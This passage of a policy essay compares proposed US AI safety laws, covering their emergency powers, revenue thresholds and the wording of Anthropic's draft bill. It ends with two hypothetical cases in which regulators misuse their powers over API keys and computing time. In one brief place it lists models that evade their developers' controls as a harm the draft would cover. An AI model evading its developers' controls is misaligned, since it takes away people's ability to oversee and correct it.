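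The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most control over development. It would let CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted" at serious and immediate danger, and the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Those aims conflict somewhat, because a law can adapt quickly only if officials can change its requirements. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

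Versions of the FRONTIER Act have already differed on who would decide whether to restrict a model. Under a June draft, a state or federal attorney general could go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The version introduced in July would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict models, even for a company's internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A secretary can probably act faster than a court but is easier for a president to influence.

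The July version limited its heaviest duties by company size. Only developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years had to retain a licensed verifier, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Such a rule would exempt the maker of an accounting assistant even if training became much cheaper, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

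Anthropic's draft has the most precise limits, covering harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The word "imminent" is a problem because a danger can be foreseeable without clearly being imminent. For example, testers might find that a model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, but have no evidence that anyone planned to try. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

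Political persuasion would clearly fall outside Anthropic's list. The SAFE AI Act might cover it, depending on how the final text defined the government's safety standards, and CAISI has already scored models on political claims. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, so a narrow federal law would not stop a state from regulating what chatbots tell voters.

### One case against each kind of body

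Imagine a catastrophe-only agency controls a registry of API keys, while a separate, comprehensive AI body can only publish reports. Terrorists use a frontier model to plan an attack with a virus. The agency then orders every API customer to identify its users and keep their questions for five years. A newspaper using the model to search leaked files on police killings refuses to record its reporters' questions, and the agency revokes its key. The order fits the agency's single purpose, because anyone could hide questions about viruses among questions about police files. The agency's charter does not mention human rights, so the newspaper cannot use it to challenge the decision. The comprehensive body can criticize the decision but cannot restore the key.

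In another scenario, the narrow agency's only power is to inspect large data centres. Under the comprehensive organization's framework convention, the same officials license AI users, allocate computing power and enforce a protocol on AI persuasion. A small country's hospitals and tax office depend on that computing power. Shortly before the country's election, a majority of the organization's members adopt a standard against "destabilizing" persuasion. Officials warn the country that it will lose computing time unless its chatbots stop helping people write campaign messages against the organization. The government, whose opponents want to leave the organization, complies the same day. The narrow agency's inspectors could count the chips in the country's data centre, but they would have no rule on persuasion to enforce and no computing power to withhold.
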